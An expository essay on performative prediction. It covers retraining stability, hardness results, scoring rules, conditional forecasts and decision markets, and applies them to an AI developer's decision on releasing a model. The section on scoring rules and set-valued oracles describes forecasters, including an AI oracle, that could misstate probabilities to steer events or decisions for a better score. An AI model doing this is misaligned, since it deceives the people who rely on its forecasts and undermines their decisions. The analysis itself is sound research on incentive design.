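Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that follow, and replace the model with the best one for those data. In the coin example, each new model is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. Starting from 0.20, retraining gives 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. Retraining here is a *contraction*, a rule that always brings two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion.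 Repeating a contraction leads to a single fixed point from any start.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining is a contraction when εβ/γ is less than 1. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. The distance between two distributions is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

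If the developer deploys a model at distance d from the old one, the data move by at most εd, so the slope of the loss at the previously best model changes by at most βεd. Because the slope increases by at least γ per unit of distance, the new best model is at most βεd/γ away from the previous one. This distance is less than d if βε/γ is below 1. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2, which is exactly the share of the distance that remains after each round.

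Retraining may never converge if the loss has no curvature. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome y is always εθ, and the loss is yθ, which is linear in θ, so γ is zero. Any positive θ produces positive outcomes, for which the best model is −1. That model produces negative outcomes, for which the best model is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable.

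A second theorem limits the distance d between any stable model and any optimal one:

d ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd, which can reduce its loss by at most Lεd. If the optimal model is to end up no worse than the stable one, this reduction must make up the difference, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd. The bound can be loose. If θ may be anywhere from 0 to 1, L is 2 for the coin and the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

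### A simulated credit score

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated bank whose applicants change their behaviour to get a better credit score. They used 18,357 records from a public data set, 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted on a loan. The bank predicts default from ten features with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Applicants can change three of the features: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they have.

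Each applicant wants a low predicted risk, but changing a feature from x to x' lowers the applicant's utility by (x' − x)²/(2ε). The applicant does best by changing it to x − εθ, where θ is the weight the bank gives that feature. A larger ε makes features easier to change, so the data respond more to the bank's weights. The changes do not affect whether an applicant defaults.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining ended near the optimal model for a small ε and oscillated for a large one.

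The guarantee was conservative. In the simulation, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so εβ/γ could be below 1 only if ε was less than about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. A second method, which adjusts the model slightly after each deployment instead of retraining it fully, still converged for the small values of ε, even though none of the values met its stricter condition. A developer therefore can't conclude that retraining will fail just because the condition isn't met. The simulation is weaker evidence about real borrowers, because a formula determined how every applicant responded.

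### When retraining never settles

Retraining can also fail because no stable model exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is (y − θ)². The outcome y is always 0 if θ is at least ½ and always 1 if θ is below ½. A model that predicts 1 produces only 0s, so retraining replaces it with one that predicts 0, which produces only 1s. Retraining keeps alternating between the two, much like the man in Death in Damascus, who prefers the other city whenever he expects to choose one. Both models have a loss of 1, the worst possible. The optimal model is ½, with a loss of 0.25, but it isn't stable either, because it produces only 0s.

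The sudden jump at ½ causes the trouble here. At least one stable model exists if the data respond smoothly enough to have a finite sensitivity ε, the loss is convex and continuous, and the possible parameters form a closed and bounded set. Finding one may still be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty rises sharply once the ratio ρ = εβ/γ passes 1. Computing even an approximately stable model is then PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that and doubt that one exists.

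Their proof disguises a hard problem as an easy-looking one. They use a simple loss for which the best model on the data from θ is some function g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g. They then take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

for a small λ. This function has the same fixed points as T. But g(θ) is only slightly different from θ, so ρ is barely above 1. The hardness remains when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. The closer ρ is to 1, the more accurate an answer one has to demand before the problem becomes hard. With a tolerance of 0.001, on the measure they use, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

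Developers could reduce ρ by adding a penalty that increases the curvature γ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a large penalty may eliminate the stable models worth having. If experts are right that PPAD-hard problems can't be solved quickly, these worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every problem. They don't rule out one that works well on the problems a bank or a school is likely to have.

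### Randomising over models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both problems by letting the developer choose at random from a collection of models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on all the data the mixture produces, and approximately stable if no single model would improve on the mixture's loss by more than a small tolerance.

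A mixture of half 0s and half 1s does not solve the alternating example. It produces equal numbers of 1s and 0s but always predicts the wrong one, so its loss is 1, while a model that always predicted ½ would have a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The developer does better by retraining on *all* the data so far instead of only the latest batch. Starting from 0, the models are then

0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

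and they approach ½. A uniform mixture over a long run of these models has an average loss close to 0.25, and no single model can do much better on the pooled data. In this case the mixture is nearly optimal as well as nearly stable.

The general theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between the total loss of the deployed models and the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, on any data. Farina and Perdomo prove that a uniform mixture over the T models from such an algorithm is stable to within regret/T, on average over the random data. The loss must be bounded, but the distribution map can be anything.

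No-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so they also hold for the data the developer observes when a population responds to the model. These data are only a sample of what each model would produce, but the sampling errors average out to zero, which leaves regret/T as the tolerance. For gradient descent on a convex loss with bounded slope, the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

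The result extends to data that depend on every earlier model as well as the current one. Music recommendations, for example, can gradually change what a listener likes. In this setting, the guarantee is that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss than the whole sequence of models on the data that actually appeared.

This is a weaker kind of stability than the original. The theorem compares the mixture with one fixed model across all of the data, so each model in the mixture may still be easy to improve on using the data it produced. The comparison also holds the data fixed, so it doesn't show that the mixture does better than another model would have done on the data its own deployment would have produced.

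### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Farina and Perdomo think it is important to allow for jumps in the probability of an outcome, because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff. In their example, Wisconsin predicted whether each middle-school student would finish high school on time. Schools offer help to students whose predictions fall below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo describe a jump in the chance of graduating at that cutoff.

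The study behind this example gives weaker evidence than that description suggests. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined four cohorts with a total of about 215,000 students. The system labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to help high-risk students first. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of high-risk students. The system therefore ranked students well, but these figures do not show whether the labels changed students' outcomes.

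To find out, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff. These students are very similar apart from the label, so the label probably caused any difference in their graduation rates.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
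| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates have the hoped-for sign, since effective help after a warning should make the warning less accurate. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. Even a real jump for students at the cutoff need not make D(θ) jump. If scores are spread out smoothly, a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, so the overall data change only a little.

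Researchers also know little about what schools did with the labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system ran from 2012 to 2023, but nobody systematically recorded the interventions that followed its predictions. This makes it hard to predict how a different model would have changed graduation rates.

### Release is stable, but withholding is optimal

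The release decision fits the same framework if the developer's policy takes the place of the model and the misuse rate takes the place of the data. Suppose the developer has been withholding its model and reviews the policy from time to time, using the latest misuse rate to value both options:

| | Misuse rate at the time | Value of release at that rate | Value of withholding at that rate | Decision | Value the developer then gets |
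|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 0.05 | 5 | −5 | Release | −10 |
| Second review | 0.20 | −10 | −20 | Keep the model released | −10 |

Every later review gives the same result as the second. Release is stable because it is the better option at the misuse rate it produces. Withholding is optimal, with a value of −5 against −10 for release, but it is not stable, because release looks better by 10 at a misuse rate of 0.05. The only stable option is therefore the worse one, and the reviews never reveal the mistake because release comes out ahead by 10 in each. The second review also values withdrawing the model at −20, but the developer would actually get −5 if withdrawal could bring the misuse rate back down to 0.05.

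Any option that dominates the others is stable in this sense, however much it changes the probabilities. If vetted release is added, with a benefit of 6 and a misuse rate of 0.08, it becomes the optimal option, at −2. Full release is still the only stable option, because it is better than vetted release by 4 at any given misuse rate.

Stability closely resembles ratifiability, the requirement that an option still look best when one supposes it has been chosen. Both tests check whether the best option in a column of a cross table is the one that goes with that column. This parallel is an interpretation, not a theorem from the performative prediction papers discussed here. Anagnostides and colleagues compare a stable model to a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's, and an optimal model to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and takes into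 account how the other will respond.

However, the columns mean different things in the two tests. In the ratifiability test, a column reflects only what the choice would reveal, and each option's own effects still count toward its value. In the stability test, DPR(θ, θ') scores θ' on the data that θ has brought about and ignores the data that θ' would bring about. Release is therefore stable but not ratifiable, since withholding has the higher causal value whichever option the developer supposes it has chosen. The dependence is purely causal, so the evidential rule also favors withholding. Under both theories, a developer who knows the distribution map should choose the optimal option.

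### Is stability worth aiming for?

The strongest reason to aim for stability is that developers seldom know the map. Retraining requires only data collected while the current model is in use, whereas finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to models nobody has deployed. Developers also have no reason to keep replacing a stable model. If the data are not very sensitive to the model, the bound on d guarantees that the stable model is close to an optimal one.

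The optimal model can be hard to compute even when the map from models to data is known. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is convex and retraining converges. Methods that reduce the risk step by step can then stop at a model that isn't optimal. When people adjust their features to satisfy a classifier, finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it can be hard even to find a classifier that no single label change would improve.

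A developer can sometimes learn enough about the map from a few deployments to find the optimal model. In the coin example, the best model was 0.20 before any deployment and 0.24 after the developer deployed 0.20. If the developer knows that the response is linear, those two results imply that ε = 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, and the formula μ/(1 − 2ε) then gives the optimal model, 0.333. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the map can still record the loss that each model had on the data its deployment produced. These losses are the entries on the diagonal, which retraining does not use.

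Ignoring the diagonal can be costly even when retraining converges quickly. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let every data point be z = 0.8θ, and consider two possible losses:

| Loss | Where retraining leads | Performative risk | What the stable model is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½θ² − θz | θ = 0 | −0.3θ² | The worst model |
| ½θ² − θz + ½z² | θ = 0 | 0.02θ² | The best model |

The extra term ½z² depends only on the data, so it cannot affect which model looks best on a given set of data. Retraining takes the same path in both cases, with εβ/γ = 0.8, but reaches the worst possible model in one and the best in the other. The harm from misuse is like this term in the release decision. At any given misuse rate, the harm is equally bad for both options, so it doesn't affect the reviews, even though the developer's choice determines how much harm there is. Wedgwood's advice to ignore how good one state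 is compared with another is unsafe when the decider can influence which state comes about.

Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk. They regard the question of when stable and optimal models coincide as important and open.

Optimality is also limited, because it depends on the loss. A bank that cares only about accurate predictions might prefer a model that makes defaults nearly certain, because they would then be easier to predict. To avoid this, the bank would need a loss that also penalizes the defaults themselves.

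Another criticism is that outcomes after deployment may be the wrong thing to predict. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue in *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* that when predictions help decide who gets something, the target should usually be a *counterfactual* outcome, such as whether a student would graduate without help. In an invented example, a school tutors every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below 0.785. One student has a 0.6 chance without tutoring and a 0.9 chance with it. Any prediction below 0.785 leads to tutoring and a true chance of 0.9, while any other prediction leads to no tutoring and a true chance of 0.6, so no prediction matches the chance that results from it.

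If tutoring would raise the student's chance only to 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 is stable, because it leads the school to tutor the student and is then correct. The same prediction would also be stable for a student whose chance was 0.7 with or without tutoring. To decide whom to tutor, the school needs to know each student's chance with tutoring and without it, and a stable prediction gives only one of these.

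## Forecasts that influence the decision they inform

In Zezulka and Genin's school example, every prediction about one student would turn out wrong. A developer that asks for a forecast before releasing a model can face the same problem. Suppose it will release the model only if the forecast chance of misuse is below 0.10. As before, the actual chance is 0.20 if it releases the model and 0.05 if it withholds it.

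| Forecast | Decision | True chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Release | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | Release | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | Withhold | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | Withhold | 0.05 |

No single number is a correct forecast, because any forecast below 0.10 makes the true chance 0.20 and any other forecast makes it 0.05. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a public-health example of a self-defeating forecast, in which a warning of rising Covid-19 cases leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which keeps cases down.

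### When a correct public forecast exists

Some twentieth-century social scientists doubted that anybody could publish a correct forecast of events that depend on what people expect. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued mathematically that such a forecast is possible, and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls that year. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises both. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. At least one exists if R is continuous and bounded.

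When the forecast is a single probability P, R(P) − P is at least 0 at P = 0 and at most 0 at P = 1. If R is continuous, then R(P) = P for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The developer's cutoff violates the continuity assumption. Just below 0.10, the difference R(P) − P is about 0.10, and at 0.10 it drops to −0.05 without passing through zero. A more gradual policy would restore the fixed point. Suppose the developer always releases at forecasts up to 0.08, never releases at forecasts of 0.12 or more, and the probability of release falls evenly from 1 to 0 in between. A forecast of about 0.105 is then correct, because the developer releases with probability 0.37 and 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.37 is about 0.105. But this forecast doesn't help the developer much, because it averages the risk of releasing with the risk of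 withholding.

The forecaster also has to find the fixed point. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing R, including how much people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone finding it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

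Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. In the threshold example, no published number equals the chance that results from it, so "accurately" must mean something weaker, such as being right on average. For example, a forecaster could advise many identical developers, telling a third of them 0.0999 and the rest 0.10. Only the first group would release, and the overall misuse rate would be 0.10, almost exactly the average forecast. Yet every developer that released would have been told 0.0999 and faced a chance of 0.20. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

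### What a forecaster gains by being wrong

A developer might hope to get better forecasts by paying for accuracy. A common method is the Brier score, −(f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if misuse occurs and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is p, the expected score is

−(p − f)² − p(1 − p)

The first term penalises error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who cannot influence p does best by reporting f = p. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if this honest report is the only best one.

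A forecaster who can influence p may score better by making the event more predictable. In the threshold example, the best forecast is exactly 0.10, the lowest that stops the release. It is wrong by 0.05 and has an expected score of −0.05. A forecast just under 0.10 allows the release and has an expected score of about −0.17.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is not limited to cutoffs. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where an incorrect forecast scores better than the correct one, even though only one forecast is correct and the forecast influences events only mildly. One such case is the coin that responds to its forecast, where announcing 0.833 gets a better Brier score than announcing the correct 0.75. In about 950 randomly generated cases with five possible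 outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.10.

Their results on designing a better rule are mixed. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on how steeply the true chance responds to the forecast, some scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to correct. But any such rule must make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others. It might pay a forecaster millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three outcomes, some error is unavoidable under any rule, and for small influences it grows at least in proportion to the influence. The two-outcome result also doesn't cover the developer's cutoff, because the true chance jumps there and so has no limit on its steepness. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that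 discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no events with audits.

Sometimes several different forecasts would each be correct if published. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run, and readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system published 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, the actual probability of a run would match the forecast. The expected Brier score of a correct forecast p is −p(1 − p), so 0.1 and 0.9 both score −0.09, and 0.6 scores −0.24. The score therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

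Retraining removes the incentive to steer events because each step treats the true chance as fixed. If retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast is performatively stable and therefore correct. In the threshold example, however, retraining never settles, and the forecast alternates forever between 0.05 and 0.20.

### Answering with a set of numbers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, wants to keep a forecaster from choosing among several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig is concerned that an AI system built only to answer questions could use that freedom to steer events. Heitzig's forecaster reports a set of probabilities instead of a single probability, and a fixed rule determines the set.

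Let f(C) be the chance of the event if the forecaster announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it gives no answer. A set is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C') : C' ⊆ C }

A reader may act as if any part C' of the announced set C were the whole answer. The resulting probability will still be in C, and every number in C results from some such reading. The forecaster must report the smallest set with this property.

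To apply this to the threshold example, one must say how the developer reacts to sets. Suppose it releases only if every number in the set is below 0.10, and withholds if it gets no answer. One finds the smallest set by starting with the empty set and adding the chances that result:

| Set so far | Chances that result from acting on its parts |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.05 |
| {0.05} | 0.05 from no answer, 0.20 from {0.05} |
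| {0.05, 0.20} | 0.20 from {0.05}, 0.05 from every other part |

The last step adds nothing, so the answer is {0.05, 0.20}. The developer withholds on hearing this answer, and the true chance is then 0.05, which is in the set. The answer would be the same if the developer released whenever it got no forecast.

A smallest set always exists, even when the reaction is discontinuous. The proof orders sets by containment and uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem from lattice theory. Enlarging C can only add to the chances that its parts produce, and by the theorem, any operation with this property on a collection like this one has a smallest fixed point. If announcements don't affect the event, the smallest set is just the ordinary forecast.

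The guaranteed answer may not be informative. In Heitzig's main example, investors read a forecast of a startup's chance of success, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all be self-fulfilling. With no forecast, the chance is 0.4. The smallest set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because repeated reactions starting from 0.4 move downwards. This set also has gaps. A second rule, which includes every self-fulfilling number, gives the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Somebody has to choose between the rules beforehand, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. A quick method for calculating an interval answer requires the reaction to be continuous and never to fall as the forecast rises, but the developer's reaction violates both conditions.

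The method also needs an estimate of f for sets that nobody will announce, but outcomes can only test the announcement that is made. The developer cannot tell from the answer {0.05, 0.20} which number belongs to which option.

### Forecasting each option separately

Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for a *conditional forecast*, which gives one probability for each action. Here the forecaster would say 0.20 if the developer releases and 0.05 if it withholds. Both numbers remain correct whatever the developer does after hearing them. The developer can then value release at −10 and withholding at −5, instead of applying a cutoff to a single probability.

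This works because the forecast influences misuse only through the decision, so it makes no further difference once one knows whether the developer released the model. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee a correct conditional forecast when one knows only which variables influence which. The condition would fail if criminals read "0.20 if released" and concluded that the model was worth stealing, because the forecast would then change the chance of misuse even if the developer withheld the model. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

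### Checking forecasts for actions nobody takes

A conditional forecast gives a probability for each of two actions, but the developer takes only one of them, so the outcome tests only one of the probabilities. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary proper scoring fails to produce honest reports for this reason.

A safer model might have a misuse chance of 0.08 if the developer releases it and 0.02 if not. With the earlier payoffs, the developer's expected payoff is 2 from releasing and −2 from withholding. After an honest forecast the developer releases, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.08 × 0.92 = −0.074. If the forecaster instead says 0.30 for release and 0.02 for withholding, the developer withholds and the expected score rises to −0.02 × 0.98 = −0.020. The lie lowers the developer's expected payoff by 4, and no outcome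 can expose it. Boeken and colleagues describe the same strategy with traffic. A forecaster who finds Route A hard to predict can announce a terrible jam there and send everyone down Route B, which is easier to predict.

One solution, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is to give every action some chance and to weight the scores. Suppose the developer takes the action that the forecasts favour with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. The forecast for the unlikely action counts one time in a hundred but at a hundred times the weight, so the expected total is

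expected score of the release forecast + expected score of the withholding forecast

This total does not depend on which action the forecasts favour, so the forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision. Saying 0.30 instead of 0.08 leaves the forecaster worse off by 0.22², or about 0.048. If an action had no chance of being chosen, its forecast would drop out of the sum and the forecaster could say anything about it. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), which concerns predictions of whether microfinance borrowers will repay, offers a counterpoint to the requirement that every possible decision have some chance of being made.

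The weighting has drawbacks. One time in a hundred the developer must do what it believes is worse, and the forecaster's payment is then enormous. The developer must also know the probabilities and actually follow the lottery. A lottery is easier to accept for choosing advertisements than for deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

Another approach avoids lotteries by giving the forecaster the same payoff as the developer, so the forecaster has no reason to trick the developer into a bad choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a rule of this kind in 2020. But many false forecasts also lead to the right choice, and they earn just as much as an accurate one. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy about the action taken, which must be smaller than the difference in value between the options. In the original release decision that difference is 5, so a forecaster who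 could gain less than 5 from the bonus would not cause the wrong decision to get it.

This secures the right action and a correct forecast for it, but not a correct forecast for the other action. The developer withholds whenever the forecast for release is above 0.15, so the forecaster could say 0.90 instead of 0.20 without losing anything. The developer must also know the minimum difference between the options in advance, although it wanted the forecast partly to learn this.

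If the developer makes many similar decisions, it can instead estimate the unpredictability term p(1 − p) from the outcomes and remove it from the score. The forecaster is then penalized only for errors about actions that the developer takes. Boeken and colleagues give an unbiased way to make this correction, but it needs at least two outcomes for each action, and a single release has only one.

### Do decision markets measure causes?

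Decision markets apply these ideas to many forecasters at once. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that they extend prediction markets, in which people with different information trade on the outcome of an event, to forecasts that inform a choice. For the release decision, traders in one market would forecast misuse if the developer releases, and traders in another would forecast misuse if it withholds. Organisers normally cancel the trades in the market for the action the developer doesn't take.

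Even honest traders with good information can mislead the developer. Suppose half of all models are safe, with a 0.02 chance of misuse after release, and half are risky, with a 0.38 chance. Developers test their models privately and release only the safe ones. The misuse rate among released models is then 0.02, while releasing a random model would give 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.20. Traders who don't know the test results should forecast a 0.02 chance of misuse if the developer releases, because they would infer from the release that the model had passed. A developer that skipped its test and relied on this price would value release at 8, when its true value is −10.

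The price is correct as a conditional probability, but it measures evidential dependence, and the developer needs to know what release would cause. Even under evidential decision theory, the developer should use its own probabilities rather than 0.02. A developer that knows it skipped the test cannot treat its own release as a sign that the model passed, much as in the tickle defence.

This kind of selection can even make a conditional forecast self-defeating. Suppose developers release everything if the market's forecast of the misuse rate among released models is below 0.10, and otherwise release only models that pass their tests. A forecast of 0.02 then leads to an actual rate of 0.20, and a forecast of 0.20 leads to a rate of 0.02. The guarantee from Boeken and colleagues does not apply because their main results assume that nothing influences both the action and the outcome, whereas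 here the model's safety influences both. They show that the guarantee holds if the forecaster also conditions on the relevant facts. Forecasts of 0.02 for releasing a model that passed and 0.38 for releasing one that failed would be correct under either policy.

The current dispute over conditional markets is about how often such corrections are available. Defenders can say that the bias disappears if the developer either publishes its test results or lets its staff trade, and then decides as soon as trading closes, because the final price would already include whatever the developer knows. Sceptics can answer that outsiders cannot check whether the developer has disclosed everything. Even full disclosure may not remove the bias from early trades. If everyone knows that the developer will release only if the closing price is low, an early trader should take a release as a sign that other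 traders have found reassuring news. She will therefore forecast a lower misuse rate for release than she thinks release would cause.

A lottery would address the sceptics' objection more directly. The developer could pick a few models at random, release them regardless of their test results, and count only the trades on those models. Release would then reveal nothing about a model's safety, so the correct price would be 0.20. The lottery gives every action a small chance of being taken, as did the earlier method for giving forecasters an incentive to report honestly. But half the models in the lottery would be risky, and releasing each of those has an expected value of 10 − 38 = −28. Without a lottery or credible disclosure, a low price may show only that developers are careful about what they release.

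## Applying the theories to an AI release decision

The release examples so far have assumed that publishing a model raises the chance of misuse from 0.05 to 0.20. A real developer has to work out what would cause such a rise, and its own choices affect the answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads the AI developer Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

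### What makes misuse depend on release

Releasing a model gives both attackers and defenders access to it. Attackers may make new plans once they have it, and some could have used another developer's model instead.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out most of these influences, following a dispute about GPT-2, a language model. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Its critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the vendor time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

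The framework has three parties: a researcher who decides what to publish, attackers and defenders. It is a checklist, with no order of moves and nobody maximising anything. Publication helps attackers less if they would get the knowledge anyway or could not use it, so it most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. It helps defenders if a good defence exists and spreads easily. An automatic update can fix a software flaw on many machines. Faked voices are harder to defend against because no update can stop people trusting a familiar voice, and criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

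AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, so the contrast between the two fields is less sharp. Defenders can patch these flaws, which counts in favour of release. But *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers now need only hours to turn a published patch into an attack, down from days or weeks. Even a good patch may therefore reach users too late.

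### Modelling how attackers respond

Adversarial risk analysis is a method for predicting what an opponent will do. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), the analyst solves the opponent's decision problem, using her own probabilities for whatever she does not know about the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs. She then chooses her best action. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) adds that the method solves the problem for only one player and does not look for an equilibrium.

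In *An adversarial risk analysis framework for software release decision support*, Soyer, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025) apply adversarial risk analysis to the timing of an AI release. The players are competing producers and their buyers. One developer estimates how the others will act, then picks its release date by weighing the costs against the faults that may remain in the system. The paper illustrates this procedure with an example but doesn't establish whether early or late release is generally better. The framework addresses the danger of faulty software, so it doesn't include attackers.

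The method could also supply the misuse probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker sees whether the developer has released the model and then decides whether to try to misuse it. Trying costs him 30. Success is worth v to him, and the developer thinks v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. He tries if v times his chance of success is more than 30:

| | Chance of success if he tries | Chance that he tries | Chance of misuse |
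|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Release | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Most of the increase comes from his greater willingness to try. If he were no more likely to try than before, release would raise the chance of misuse only to about 0.07.

*The Oracle's Gambit* has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing how many weeks the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or to neither. The other two then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks, choosing their actions at the same moment each week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, or wait for a patch and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes another nine weeks to reach all users. The attacker maximises damage and the defender minimises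 it. The lab maximises

defender's welfare − c × (weeks it keeps the model from the attacker)

where c is the weekly cost of delay.

Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, to estimate each side's weekly chance of completing each step with different AI models. Adding up the average waiting times for a single flaw shows why equal access does not help the defender:

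| | Attacker has a working attack after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have the newer Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The newer model makes both sides faster, but it doubles the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender has it, the patch comes before the attack. With two flaws and a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay, the lab's best choice is to give the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces attacks by about a fifth and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage an attack does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. The delay lowers the lab's payoff by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so its net gain is 2.28. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated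 rates at random, some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of cases.

The direction of this result is more credible than the figure of 24 weeks. There are no public data on the losses from delay, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value for them at which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. They also assume that attackers cannot get the model early and that no other lab releases a similar one. Competition could shorten the delay considerably. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models firms that gain by releasing first and do not bear all of the resulting harm. In equilibrium, these firms release earlier than is best for society.

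In *The Oracle's Gambit* and in the example of the single attacker, the attacker responds to what the developer has done. The developer's policy therefore affects the misuse rate causally, and the evidential and causal rules both evaluate each policy using the misuse rate it would produce.

### Adding a staged release

A staged release gives the model to selected users first and to others later. Suppose that its benefit is 6 and its misuse probability is 0.07, slightly below the 0.08 assumed earlier for vetted release because defenders have time to fix flaws before access widens. The total is 6 − 7 = −1, compared with −5 for withholding and −10 for full release. For each pair, the limit on the rise in misuse is the difference in benefit divided by the harm:

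| | Limit on the rise | Actual rise | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release against withholding | 0.10 | 0.15 | Withholding, by 5 |
| Staged release against withholding | 0.06 | 0.02 | Staged release, by 4 |
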